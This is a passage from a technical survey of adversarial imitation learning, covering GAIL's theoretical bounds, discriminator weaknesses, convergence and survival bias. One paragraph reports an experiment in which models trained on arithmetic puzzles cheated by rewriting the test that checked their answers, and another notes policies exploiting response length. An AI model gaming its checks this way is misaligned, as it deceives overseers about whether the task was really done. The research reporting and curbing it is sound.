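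Cloning did better in later experiments. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) used Ho and Ermon's demonstrators and found that cloning could match them with ten recordings, though usually not with one. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that cloning with weight decay, which discourages large network parameters, nearly matched the demonstrator even with little data. They stress the difference between complete recordings and ones with most steps removed. A run of these tasks can last 1,000 steps, so four complete recordings may contain 4,000 examples, compared with about 200 in the 2016 experiments. Part of GAIL's lead over cloning was therefore due to the sparse data.

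GAIL's results have also been hard to reproduce consistently across tasks. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) reports uneven results for GAIL on the same family of simulated robots despite substantial tuning. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues studied more than 500,000 trained agents in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) and found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. Methods that do well on demonstrations from a trained policy, like those used to test GAIL in 2016, may do badly on demonstrations from people.

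### A discriminator that sees only listed features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) combines GAIL's discriminator with a short list of features to train language models. The discriminator receives only eight numbers for each response, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. It computes a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their products, so a person can inspect what the reward depends on.

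The experiment started with a model already trained on 4,000 demonstrations by supervised learning. A judge model preferred its responses to those of the original model in 79.0% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Further training on the discriminator's reward raised this to 85.8%. Training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it to 73.8%, which suggests that the demonstrations conveyed how much of each quality to aim for, not just that more is better.

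The short list brings back the old limitation that two responses with the same eight numbers get the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. The bound for every bounded reward therefore no longer applies. Wiliński and colleagues also found that the policy could exploit response length as a shortcut. Because the list was short and the features had names, the researchers could identify the problem and test whether retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest responses would suppress it.

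## Does a trained discriminator still bound the performance gap?

A trained discriminator can bound the performance gap if the true reward is a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator's network could represent. But for the networks people train, the error terms in this bound are usually too large for it to be useful. The Jensen–Shannon bound avoids both the condition on the reward and these error terms by assuming an ideal discriminator, which can represent any function and is trained on the true occupancy measures. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed how much depends on that assumption.

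### What a limited discriminator measures

Arora and colleagues compared a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a finite sample from it. However large the sample, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, the largest possible value, because an ideal discriminator can output 1 at the sampled points and 0 everywhere else. The same problem arises with recordings in which no state occurs twice, so even an apprentice that drove exactly like the demonstrator would get the worst possible score.

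Real discriminators have a limited number of parameters, so they measure something weaker. Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent with different parameters. The neural network distance is

d_F(p_E, p_π) = max_{f∈F} [average of f under p_E − average of f under p_π],

where p_E and p_π are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the apprentice, scaled to add up to 1. This is an integral probability metric with discriminators in place of rewards. GAIL's objective also contains logarithms, which are left out here for simplicity.

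Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this distance can be estimated from samples. Arora and colleagues proved that for a network with p parameters, about p/ε² samples from each distribution are enough to estimate it to within ε, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is about a million samples. The proof works because small changes to the parameters barely change the function, so it is enough to check a finite set of discriminators.

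The same theorem also shows that if a million samples are enough, the distribution that only repeats those samples is within 0.1 of the true one. No discriminator of that size can reliably tell them apart, even if it trains on far more data. This is a serious flaw for image generation, because a generator could pass the test with little variety. Imitation learning requires less, because a small distance guarantees a small performance gap if the true reward belongs to F, however much the apprentice's behaviour differs in other ways.

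### From distance to performance gap

The 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues turns the distance into a bound on the performance gap. Suppose that the apprentice trains on m state-action pairs from the demonstrator and m of its own, and that no discriminator's output exceeds M in size. Then with probability at least 1−δ,

performance gap ≤ ‖r*‖_F/(1−γ) × [A + ε_opt + 2R_E + 2R_π + 12M√(ln(2/δ)/m)].

- A is the smallest distance from the recordings that any available policy can achieve, and ε_opt is how much further away the trained policy may be. Together they bound the training error, the distance that remains on the samples.
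- R_E and R_π are the Rademacher complexities of F on the demonstrator's and the apprentice's samples. To calculate one, label each sample +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the discriminator whose outputs best match the labels, and average the match over many sets of tosses. The result is near 0 for a very simple class and M for a class that can fit any labels.
- The last term is the remaining sampling error, which halves when m quadruples.
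- The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, which converts an average per step into a discounted total.
- ‖r*‖_F, the compatible coefficient, measures how hard it is to build the true reward out of discriminators.

The compatible coefficient comes from the theorem's main condition, that the true reward lies in the linear span of F:

r* = c₀ + c₁f₁ + … + c_nf_n, with every f_i in F.

The constant c₀ adds the same amount to both policies' values, so it cancels. Each of the other terms increases the per-step gap by at most |c_i| times the distance. When c_i is negative, this bound requires F to also contain −f_i, up to a constant, which a network can usually provide by reversing the signs in its last layer. The compatible coefficient is the smallest possible sum of the |c_i|.

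Abbeel and Ng's assumption is a special case. If F contained only their k features and each feature's negative, its span would be every weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and their limit on the weights would keep the compatible coefficient at or below 1. If F is a class of neural networks, its span is far larger, because sums of simple networks can approximate any continuous function of the state and action. The true reward is therefore much more likely to be in the span or close to it. If it is only close, the representation error adds its usual term to the bound.

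However, the condition is harder to check than a list of features. A designer can read the list and notice that cyclists are missing. With a network, the compatible coefficient may be large, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the true reward. Suppose the true reward deducts 0.5 for driving too close to a cyclist, but no discriminator in F changes by more than 0.1 between a safe distance and an unsafe one. The coefficients must then add up to at least 5, which makes the bound at least five times as large as with a coefficient of 1.

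### Many recordings or long ones

The usual calculation of Rademacher complexity assumes independent samples, but consecutive moments of a drive are very similar. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) addressed this dependence in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their R-distance is the largest difference in average reward per step between two policies, over all reward functions in a class R. They use long-run averages without discounting, so the effective horizon doesn't appear.

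Chen and colleagues assume that the rewards are bounded and that the demonstrator's behaviour is stationary and mixes exponentially fast. Stationary means that the recordings start in states as common as they are in the long run. Mixing means that two moments become nearly independent when they are far enough apart. With n recordings of T steps each, the R-distance to the demonstrator exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most the optimisation error plus a term of order

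B√((log N + log(1/δ)) · ζ/(nT)).

Here B is the largest reward, and ζ is roughly how many steps apart two moments must be to be nearly independent. N is the covering number, the number of functions needed for every reward in the class to be close to one of them. The proof cuts each recording into blocks and analyses the odd and even blocks separately, so that the blocks in each group are far enough apart to be treated as independent.

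Ten recordings of 1,000 steps with ζ = 50 are therefore equivalent to about 200 independent samples. One recording of 10,000 steps would be nearly as informative, since ζ grows only slowly with T. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, by contrast, only the number of recordings counts. The difference comes from the mixing assumption, which can fail. If a driver takes the motorway on some days and goes through town on others, a long recording of a motorway trip contains no information about driving in town.

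This theorem bounds the R-distance, not the performance gap under a separate true reward. If the true reward belongs to R, a bound on the performance gap follows immediately. Otherwise, that bound needs an extra condition, such as Xu and colleagues' linear span condition.

### How large should the class be?

In both theorems, a smaller class of discriminators has lower complexity and so needs less data. But a class can be too small. In an extreme case given by Xu and colleagues, the class contains only constant functions, so the distance is always zero, whatever the apprentice does. Enlarging the class reduces the compatible coefficient but increases the complexity terms.

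*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that discriminators can detect every difference between two distributions if their weighted sums can approximate every continuous function. A fairly small class can meet this condition, and the amount of data needed depends on the class rather than its span, so discrimination and generalization conflict less than they seem to. The drawback is that a reward far from any single discriminator may need large weights, which make the compatible coefficient large.

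Experiments support a compromise between a flexible discriminator and a restricted one. Xu and colleagues added a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply between similar inputs. On simulated robots, a moderate penalty worked better than none or a very strong one. Chen and colleagues compared training a whole neural network with training only its last layer, which gives a much smaller class of discriminators. Training the whole network led to slightly better performance on their three tasks, but was less stable and took longer.

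More recent theory still requires a limit on the reward class. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves faster rates for adversarial imitation, assuming that the classes of rewards and value functions have finite covering numbers. It also assumes Bellman completeness, which roughly means that the value function class can represent the result of each planning step for any reward in the reward class.

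### The size of the bounds

For the networks people use, these bounds are usually too large to guarantee anything. One example is Xu and colleagues' theorem with a compatible coefficient of 1, M = 1, a discount of 0.99 and a 5% chance of failure. With 4,000 state-action pairs, about as many as in GAIL's smallest set of humanoid demonstrations, the last term alone adds 36 to the bound. Reducing that term to 1 would take about 5.3 million independent pairs.

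The complexity terms can be worse. If the network can fit any set of random labels, each Rademacher complexity equals M, and together they add 4M inside the brackets. But two averages of numbers between −M and M cannot differ by more than 2M, so the bound is useless. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks in general. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) evaluated a Rademacher bound numerically and found that even an optimistic version was vacuous. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), some related bounds tend to increase with more data.

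Chen and colleagues' corollary for neural networks gives a similar result. Its main term is of order √(d²L log(L√(d·nT/ζ)) / (nT/ζ)) for a network with L layers of width d, provided that no layer can increase the norm of its input. Their experiments used a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units and 500 recordings per task, or 500,000 pairs at 1,000 steps per recording. Even if every pair were independent and the unstated constant were 1, the bound for this network would be about 8.4, while the R-distance cannot exceed 2.9. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about five billion pairs.

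These bounds are also a poor guide to choosing a network. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the complexity grows with the number of layers L as L^{3/2}b^{L−1}, where b limits how much each layer can stretch its input. With b = 2, going from three layers to five multiplies it by about 8.6. Yet they saw no significant effect on GAIL's performance when they changed the number of layers. An apprentice can perform well even when the bound is useless, but the theorem then can't explain why.

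### What an accuracy of 50% proves

The neural network distance is a maximum over all discriminators in the class, but training produces only one of them. In practice, people often judge the match by whether that discriminator can still distinguish the apprentice from the demonstrator. If it can, the distance is large. Its failure doesn't provide the upper bound that the theorem needs, because another discriminator in the same class might have succeeded.

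Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL to play a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball into the other's goal. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, close to chance, but the apprentice played badly and mostly drifted towards the centre. It also commanded its maximum speed of 1 m/s on 99.65% of steps, while the demonstrator never exceeded 0.2 m/s. Checking speed alone would have distinguished them almost every time. One possible reason for the low accuracy is that Sohm and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the apprentice's samples rose above 75%, to keep training stable. They do not settle what caused the poor play.

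A discriminator's failure is more informative when its class is simple enough to search completely. The language-model discriminator of Wiliński and colleagues weighs only 44 numbers: eight features and their squares and pairwise products. Finding the best weights is a concave problem, so there are no local optima to get stuck in. They show that this discriminator can do no better than random guessing exactly when the averages of all 44 numbers match. An accuracy of 50% after full training would therefore guarantee a match only on those averages, and perhaps only on the training samples.

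Even then, the result applies only to the policy that the discriminator was trained against. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator and continued to train the policy, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the discriminator associated length with the demonstrations. By the end, it scored a demonstration higher than one of the policy's responses in only about 8% of comparisons. An independent judge preferred the policy's responses to the original model's in 58.1% of decided comparisons. When the discriminator was regularly retrained, that figure was 85.8%, and responses stayed at around 648 tokens.

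### Differences that don't matter

A discriminator can also distinguish the apprentice from the expert by differences that are irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. Their version of GAIL ended each attempt once the arm began to succeed, because a successful apprentice leaves the discriminator with only irrelevant differences to use. Its reward was about 165 out of a possible 200, but fell to about 30 when they added two other blocks irrelevant to the task.

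The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new human demonstrations below 0.5, classifying them as the apprentice's. The difference between the two scores directly measures the sampling error, which was therefore at least about 0.5 for this class. In a further test, Żołna and colleagues started the apprentice's training attempts from the recorded block positions, so that memorising them no longer helped the discriminator, and the apprentice did much better.

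In another experiment, they changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, which also hurt GAIL's performance. The block positions came from the same distribution for human and apprentice, so more demonstrations would eventually have made memorising them useless. But neither more data nor any policy could remove the difference in colour, so it increases A, the smallest achievable distance in Xu and colleagues' theorem. The theorem still holds, but the bound is large even for an apprentice that lifts the block perfectly.

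*SeMAIL* (2023) found the same effect when the demonstrator's and apprentice's videos had different backgrounds. The discriminator assigned a near-zero probability that the apprentice's behaviour was the demonstrator's, so the apprentice had almost nothing to learn from. When the discriminator used only the task-relevant parts of the image, the probability rose to nearly 0.5 and the reward became useful. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes a similar problem early in training, when the discriminator quickly learns to distinguish the apprentice from the demonstrator perfectly and gives everything the apprentice does the same poor score.

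Making the discriminator weaker doesn't solve this, because the irrelevant difference may be the easiest one to learn, and the discriminator must still be able to detect where the red block is. Żołna and colleagues instead penalised it for distinguishing the first ten frames of the demonstrations from the first ten frames of the apprentice's attempts. Neither has started the task at that point, so any difference between them is irrelevant. With this penalty, the apprentice earned about 180 despite the extra blocks. However, the method still depended on randomly distorting the images during training, without which the apprentice earned only about 10.

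Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for language models in *Right in the Right Way*. They rewarded a model for writing stories that did well with a judge and that a discriminator mistook for human-written ones. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, which made the length of the model's stories swing up and down during training. Training was steadier and reached a higher reward when the discriminator read only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. The designer chooses which properties matter, much as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but writes a prompt instead of a list of formulas.

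### The reward as a classifier

In his Arbital comparison of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with mimicry, Paul Christiano prefers to call the learned "reward" a classifier, because its purpose is to recognise the human. A high score is therefore evidence that the apprentice resembles the demonstrator in the ways the classifier can measure, not that the apprentice is doing the task well.

How far we can trust the apprentice then depends on the classifier. A linear classifier detects only habits that show in the listed features. A neural network can detect many more, including harmful ones that nobody thought to list, but it can also penalise the apprentice for irrelevant differences, such as the colour of its gripper. Neither classifier gives assurance about differences that it can't represent or hasn't learned to use.

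Damani and colleagues report an encouraging result on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Models that first learned from demonstrations and were then trained to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding a discriminator's score to the reward reduced cheating to 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained it. Cheating increased briefly early in training, and Damani and colleagues suspect that it then fell because the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model. They don't claim that this will always work, and here the cheating was plainly visible in the output that the discriminator read.

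Christiano's remedy of changing the demonstrations requires the human to find out how the classifier distinguishes them from the AI's behavior. If the classifier is linear, reading its weights may be enough. If it is more complex, the human could test how its output changes with different inputs, or use interpretability tools. A human who can't move the way the AI does could give simple instructions to an AI-controlled character and use the resulting behavior as the demonstration.

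He also argues that, contrary to the common view, mimicry can go beyond human ability, because human demonstrators can themselves use AI systems. He thinks the main difficulty is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal another way. For example, a robot arm with the wrong colour of gripper can lift the block perfectly and still be distinguishable from the demonstrator.

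## Does training reach the policy that the theorem describes?

The 2004 and 2007 algorithms keep the optimisation error, ε_opt, small by using a near-perfect solver and a mixture of policies. GAIL instead takes small gradient steps and keeps only the last policy. Several later methods that take small steps provably converge, but nearly all of these proofs concern an average over the policies seen in training, and they need conditions that a deep network may not meet.

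### Circling the demonstrator

Small steps can fail even in a very simple game. Suppose the demonstrator tailgates 40% of the time. Let x be the apprentice's share of tailgating minus the demonstrator's, and let w be the reward for tailgating. The apprentice adjusts x to increase x·w, and the adversary adjusts w to decrease it. With a step size of 0.1, each round changes x to x + 0.1w and w to w − 0.1x. The pair (x, w) then spirals slowly outwards around (0, 0), where the apprentice matches the demonstrator. After 100 rounds it is 64% further from that point than at the start.

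Averaging the policies over rounds works much better. If w starts at zero, one full circle takes about 63 rounds, and the apprentice's average error over those rounds is about a thousandth of its initial error. A mixed policy that picks one of the 63 policies at random therefore nearly matches the demonstrator, although most of the individual policies do not. MWAL's regret argument bounds the same kind of average, so MWAL has to return a mixture. Another remedy is to penalise large rewards. If the adversary's objective includes a penalty of λw²/2, with λ larger than the step size, the iterates spiral inward and the last policy converges too.

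Networks add a second difficulty because the game is linear in the occupancy measure but not convex in the network's parameters. The average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, but averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their occupancy measures. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's policy unchanged, yet averaging the original and swapped parameters can give a different policy. Without convexity, gradient steps can stop at a stationary point that is not the best solution. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* that Chen and colleagues' result for GAIL guarantees convergence only to a stationary point.

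### Doing without the solver

One response is to keep the solver and call it less often. In the Frank–Wolfe analysis by Zahavy and colleagues, away steps shrink the squared distance to the demonstrator's feature expectations at least as fast as exp(−ρt) after t rounds, where

ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k).

C is a distance that describes the shape of the set of achievable feature expectations. It is small if some face of that set lies close to the corners not on that face. C depends on the task, and Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it from below. With 64 features, a discount of 0.99 and C = 1, shrinking the squared distance to about a third of its value could take five million rounds, each of which requires solving a whole decision process.

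Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the solver. Their apprentice doesn't know the transition probabilities and learns in episodes of H steps. It works with costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and each episode goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy once and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Estimate the Q-value of each action in each state, which is the expected total cost from then on. Subtract a bonus from the cost of actions that the apprentice has rarely tried.
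3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−tQ), where t is a step size, and rescale. Costly actions become a little less likely.
4. Raise the cost of state-action pairs on which the apprentice spends more time than the demonstrator, lower the cost of the others, and clip the results to between 0 and 1.

Steps 3 and 4 are both forms of mirror descent, which stays close to its previous answer and has low regret even when the other player keeps changing. After K episodes and with N recordings, the average performance gap over all the policies used in training is at most of order

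√(H⁴|S|²|A|/K) + √(H³|S||A|/N),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof adds up the regret of the two players and the error in the demonstrator's estimated occupancy measure. More practice shrinks the first term, but only more recordings shrink the second.

On the 128 by 128 grid with 100 steps per episode, no gap can exceed 100. Reducing each term to 10 would take about 10¹⁵ episodes and 655 million recordings, if the unstated constants are 1. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the number of states with a number of features, d. With d = 64 and the same horizon, its bound requires about 260 billion episodes and 41 million recordings. But both the reward and the transition probabilities must be linear in known features.

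Exploration helps an apprentice that has few recordings of the demonstrator, because it strays into states that the demonstrator never showed it and has to learn how to get back. With unlimited recordings, exploration would be wasteful. Shani and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without the exploration bonuses on a small finite task, averaging over 400 runs. The bonuses lowered the regret for every number of recordings they tried.

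### Networks wide enough to be nearly linear

Zhang and colleagues proved that a version of GAIL with neural networks converges to the global optimum. The policy, the reward and the Q-function are each a network with one hidden layer of m units, and all three start from the same random parameters. Each round updates the reward with an ordinary gradient step and the policy with a natural gradient step, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities.

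The proof relies on the network's width m being very large, so that the parameters hardly have to move to change the output. Over such short distances, the output is almost linear in the parameters. This makes the game almost convex again, so regret arguments like those for the older algorithms apply. After T rounds, the demonstrator's largest lead over the learner under any reward in the network's class is of order 1/√T, plus a bias from the regulariser.

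The required width is of order T⁶, so a hundred rounds would need about 10¹² hidden units, even with every constant set to 1. A typical network in this field has a few hundred or a thousand units per layer. At the width the theorem requires, the features barely change during training, so the theorem covers something close to the old linear method with a huge number of random features, and not the feature learning that makes deep networks attractive.

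The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities have a particular linear form, though an infinite-dimensional one, and that in every round the apprentice already spends a reasonable share of its time wherever the demonstrator does. Shani and colleagues observe that the second assumption removes the need to explore. That assumption is strong for a humanoid robot that starts by falling over, because its first policies almost never reach the states of a running demonstrator. The theorem is about a mixed policy, so it doesn't cover the last policy.

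### OPT-AIL: optimism instead of coverage

OPT-AIL, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, makes the apprentice find the demonstrator's states for itself. Its rewards and Q-functions can come from any class of functions that meets the theorem's conditions. Each round has four steps:

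1. Run the latest policy for one episode and add the recording to the data.
2. Choose a reward r_k by a no-regret method, based on the demonstrator's estimated lead over every earlier policy.
3. Choose a Q-function that has a small Bellman error on all the data so far and also predicts a high value for the starting state.
4. Let the new policy take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

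Q-values here are expected rewards, so higher is better. The Bellman error is the difference between an action's Q-value and the sum of its immediate reward and the best Q-value in the next state. After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of its K policies at random.

Write L_k(r) for the demonstrator's lead over the k-th policy under the reward r, and r* for the true reward. The expected performance gap is then exactly

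average of [L_k(r*) − L_k(r_k)] + average of L_k(r_k).

The first average, the reward error, is the adversary's regret against r*, or how much better the adversary would have done by choosing r* in every round. A no-regret method keeps this error small whatever policies the apprentice plays, as long as r* belongs to the reward class.

The second average is the policy error, which is the demonstrator's lead under the rewards that the adversary actually chose. Optimism controls this error. The best Q-function for r_k has no Bellman error, so it is always a candidate in step 3. Because that step favours high predictions, the chosen function predicts a value that is roughly at least the best possible under r_k, and so at least the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's lead is then at most the difference between the predicted value and what the policy earned. If the prediction was accurate, the lead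 is small. If it was too high, the episode reached situations that the earlier data did not cover, and the new recording helps to correct the mistake.

This argument needs a limit on how often a function can fit all the past data and still be wrong about the next policy, and the generalised eluder coefficient, d_GEC, provides it. The coefficient is the smallest number for which the Bellman errors on earlier episodes control the total overestimate across all rounds. It is low for finite tasks of moderate size and for tasks that are linear in a moderate number of features. For a walking robot and a deep network, a low coefficient is an assumption, and training does not check it.

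The theorem also requires that, for every reward in the reward class, the Q-function class contain the best Q-function and be Bellman complete. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires these conditions for only one reward. Here the reward changes in every round, so enlarging the reward class to include the true reward also makes the conditions harder to meet. Xu and colleagues name completeness as a limitation and point to newer reinforcement learning techniques that might remove it.

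Under these conditions, and leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the gap is at most ε plus the two optimisation errors if

N ≥ H² log N_R / ε² and K ≥ H⁴ d_GEC log(N_Q N_R) / ε²,

where N_R and N_Q are the covering numbers of the rewards and Q-functions. Both requirements are polynomial, meaning that they grow as powers of the horizon and of 1/ε rather than exponentially. They can still be enormous. Take 100 steps, a gap of 1, a d_GEC of 10 and covering numbers whose logarithms are 1,000 each. The formulas then give ten million recordings and two trillion episodes.

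The experiments used between one and ten recordings and 500,000 steps of interaction on eight simulated control tasks. OPT-AIL matched or beat five other methods on all of them. With a single recording, it was the only method to come close to the demonstrator on three tasks, in which a finger spins an object, a two-legged walker runs and a one-legged robot hops. The bound is far too loose to explain this success, but the theory did shape the algorithm. The theory also explains why an existing practice works, that of training the discriminator on all of the apprentice's stored behaviour instead of only its latest. This practice comes close to minimising the sum of all past losses, which is what a standard no-regret method does.

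Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep the no-regret reward but learn a model of the environment. Their bound depends on how much the total reward varies from run to run, so it shrinks as the environment and the policy become more predictable. They also construct a family of hard tasks on which, when recordings are limited, no algorithm can succeed with substantially less interaction than theirs. For general function classes, the amount of interaction they require is therefore close to the worst-case minimum, though the apprentice still needs a class of models that suits the environment.

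### Why cloning first barely helps

Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy, but several groups have found that this helps little, including Orsini and colleagues, who compared more than 50 design choices. The cloned policy tends to get worse as soon as adversarial training begins.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace this to the reward, which still starts out random. For finite state and action spaces, they bound the gap by three terms:

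- The reward error is [L₁(r*) − L₁(r₁)]/K, where r₁ is the initial reward.
- The policy error depends on how far the initial policy is from the demonstrator's. Cloning reduces it to order √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN)).
- The statistical error, of order √(|S||A|H²/N), comes from having only N recordings.

After the first reward, r₁, the algorithm in the theorem always picks the reward that maximises the demonstrator's lead on the recordings, so the true reward cannot give a larger lead there. This is why only r₁ appears in the reward error. But the first policy update follows r₁, so if r₁ happens to favour tailgating, a cloned policy that drives carefully will start to tailgate.

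The formula explains an early setback better than a lasting one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward error is at most 2H/K, which after 100 rounds is 2% of the largest possible value. In practice the setback probably lasts longer, because a reward network changes in small steps and can stay misleading for many rounds, a case the proposition doesn't cover.

Xu and colleagues' method, CoPT-AIL, sets the initial reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability under the cloned policy. If the clone steers away from a car with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, those actions start with rewards of −0.11 and −2.30. This takes almost no extra computation, since the clone already exists.

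The choice rests on an identity. Suppose the demonstrator is "soft-optimal", which means that it maximises the true reward plus an entropy bonus. Then

log π_E(a|s) = r*(s,a) − V(s) + expected V(next state),

where V is the best achievable value of reward plus bonus from a state onwards. When these terms are added up along an episode, the values cancel except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. (This is potential shaping, to which a later section returns.) The logarithm therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does and gives the same performance gaps, even though it is a different function.

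With this initial reward, the reward error falls to order C|S||A|H²/(KN), where C is the largest ratio, over all states and times, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the demonstrator does. Xu and colleagues argue that the clone's accumulated mistakes do little harm to the reward, because the reward scores single actions and doesn't have to carry out a whole episode. That is plausible near the demonstrator's path, but C is large when the clone drifts into states that the demonstrator rarely visits.

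The proof also assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, which is a stronger assumption than most of the theory in this field makes. A driver who tailgates out of habit is not soft-optimal for a reward that penalises tailgating, but the initial reward would give tailgating a high score.

Xu and colleagues show that their bound is better than that of Shani and colleagues when N is at least of order C√(|S||A|H²/K). On the 128 by 128 grid with 100 steps and 10,000 episodes, that is 256 recordings if C = 1. With that many recordings, the statistical error alone is about 1,600, although no gap can exceed 100. The error drops below 100 only when there are more recordings than state-action pairs. The theorem supports the idea of pretraining the reward but guarantees nothing for a robot with continuous states and ten recordings.

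The evidence for such robots is experimental, since the bounds assume finitely many states and exact Q-values. Xu and colleagues tested networks on eight control tasks with continuous states, giving each method 10 or 20 recordings and running it three times. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the reward as well was faster and steadier on all eight. They also measured the initial reward error directly on six of the tasks, and it fell from 56.8 to 1.5 for a standing walker and from 35.2 to 0.6 for the hopper. These results fit the diagnosis well, regardless of the size of the bound.

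### When the sign of the reward decides

Convergence also depends on when episodes end. The theorems above assume that every episode has the same fixed length or runs forever. All policies then spend the same total discounted time, so adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's value equally. But in many simulators, a run stops when the robot falls or completes the task. If the program gives no reward after that point, stopping is worth zero, and it matters whether the other rewards are positive or negative.

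Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 everywhere, where D is the estimated probability that the behaviour is the apprentice's. With a discount of 0.99, three common forms of the reward give these totals:

| Reward per step | Sign | Run that stops after 20 steps | Run that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log D | Always positive | 12.6 | 69.3 |
| log(1−D) | Always negative | −12.6 | −69.3 |
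| log(1−D) − log D | Either | 0 | 0 |

The positive form of the reward gives the apprentice more total reward the longer an episode lasts, which may have helped GAIL's robots stay upright in 2016. Under the negative form, they would have had an incentive to end the episode by falling over as soon as possible.

The effect reverses if success ends the run. Suppose the demonstrator reaches a goal in 20 steps. An apprentice that copies this perfectly earns 12.6 under the positive form. One that loiters near the goal forever still earns 0.22 per step when the discriminator assigns an 80% probability to the loitering being the apprentice's. Its total is 22, so the apprentice does better by never finishing. The sign of the reward can therefore produce either a good score or a failure, regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

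Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues described this survival bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2019). They fix it by continuing every finished run in an artificial final state, for which the discriminator learns a reward. All policies then spend the same total time, as the theory requires. Orsini and colleagues found this treatment crucial in tasks with runs of varying length. They also found that the best form of the reward differed between artificial and human demonstrations, which none of the convergence theorems would predict.

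The control tasks used to test OPT-AIL and CoPT-AIL run for a fixed number of steps, so survival bias can't have inflated those results. This also means the results don't show how either method would perform when runs can end early.

### What the programs do differently

Even with episodes of fixed length, the programs in the experiments differ from the algorithms in the theorems:

| Part | In the theorem | In the experiments |
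|---|---|---|
| OPT-AIL's reward | A no-regret choice from the whole class | A gradient step with a gradient penalty |
| OPT-AIL's Q-function | Close to the best in the class, with an optimism term | A gradient step against a delayed copy of the network, with the same term |
| CoPT-AIL's reward after the first round | The exact worst case for the current policy | A gradient step with a penalty on very negative rewards |
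| CoPT-AIL's Q-function | Exact | A network trained on stored data |
| Policy that counts | A random one from training | The current one |

OPT-AIL's theorem allows for imperfect optimisation, since both optimisation errors appear in the bound. But gradient descent on a deep network is not guaranteed to make these errors small, and measuring them would require knowing the best network in the class. No theorem here covers the delayed copies, the relative learning rates or the strength of the penalties, which can matter a great deal. In CoPT-AIL's program, the reward network learns thirty times more slowly than the Q-function, and doubling the reward penalty from its usual strength reduced performance.

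The training method may also explain some failures that seemed to come from the reward class. Shani and colleagues built a deep version of their algorithm, without the exploration bonuses, and compared linear costs with neural ones on simulated robots, using ten recordings per task. The linear version did almost as well as the neural one, and both did better than GAIL, although methods with linear costs had failed badly on some of these robots in Ho and Ermon's experiments. Shani and colleagues also replaced TRPO with a policy optimiser that reuses old data and follows the mirror-descent update more closely, which improved all three methods significantly. Limiting how sharply the costs could change between similar states made both the neural version and GAIL more stable, though it could slow GAIL down.

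## How many demonstrations do supervised and adversarial imitation need?

Having too few demonstrations limits performance even when training is perfect. Behavioural cloning needs only recordings, whereas adversarial methods such as GAIL also need extensive practice in the environment. The main theoretical argument for this extra practice was that cloning seemed to need far more demonstrations on long tasks. Work since 2024 has weakened this argument. Which approach needs fewer demonstrations now depends less on task length than on whether it is easier to find a small class of policies that contains the demonstrator's policy or a small class of rewards that contains the true reward.

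### How mistakes compound

Cloning errors compound because one early mistake can reduce performance for the rest of a run. If each of the H steps in a run is worth at most one point, and a cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator on a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrator's own runs, the performance gap between them is at most H²ε.

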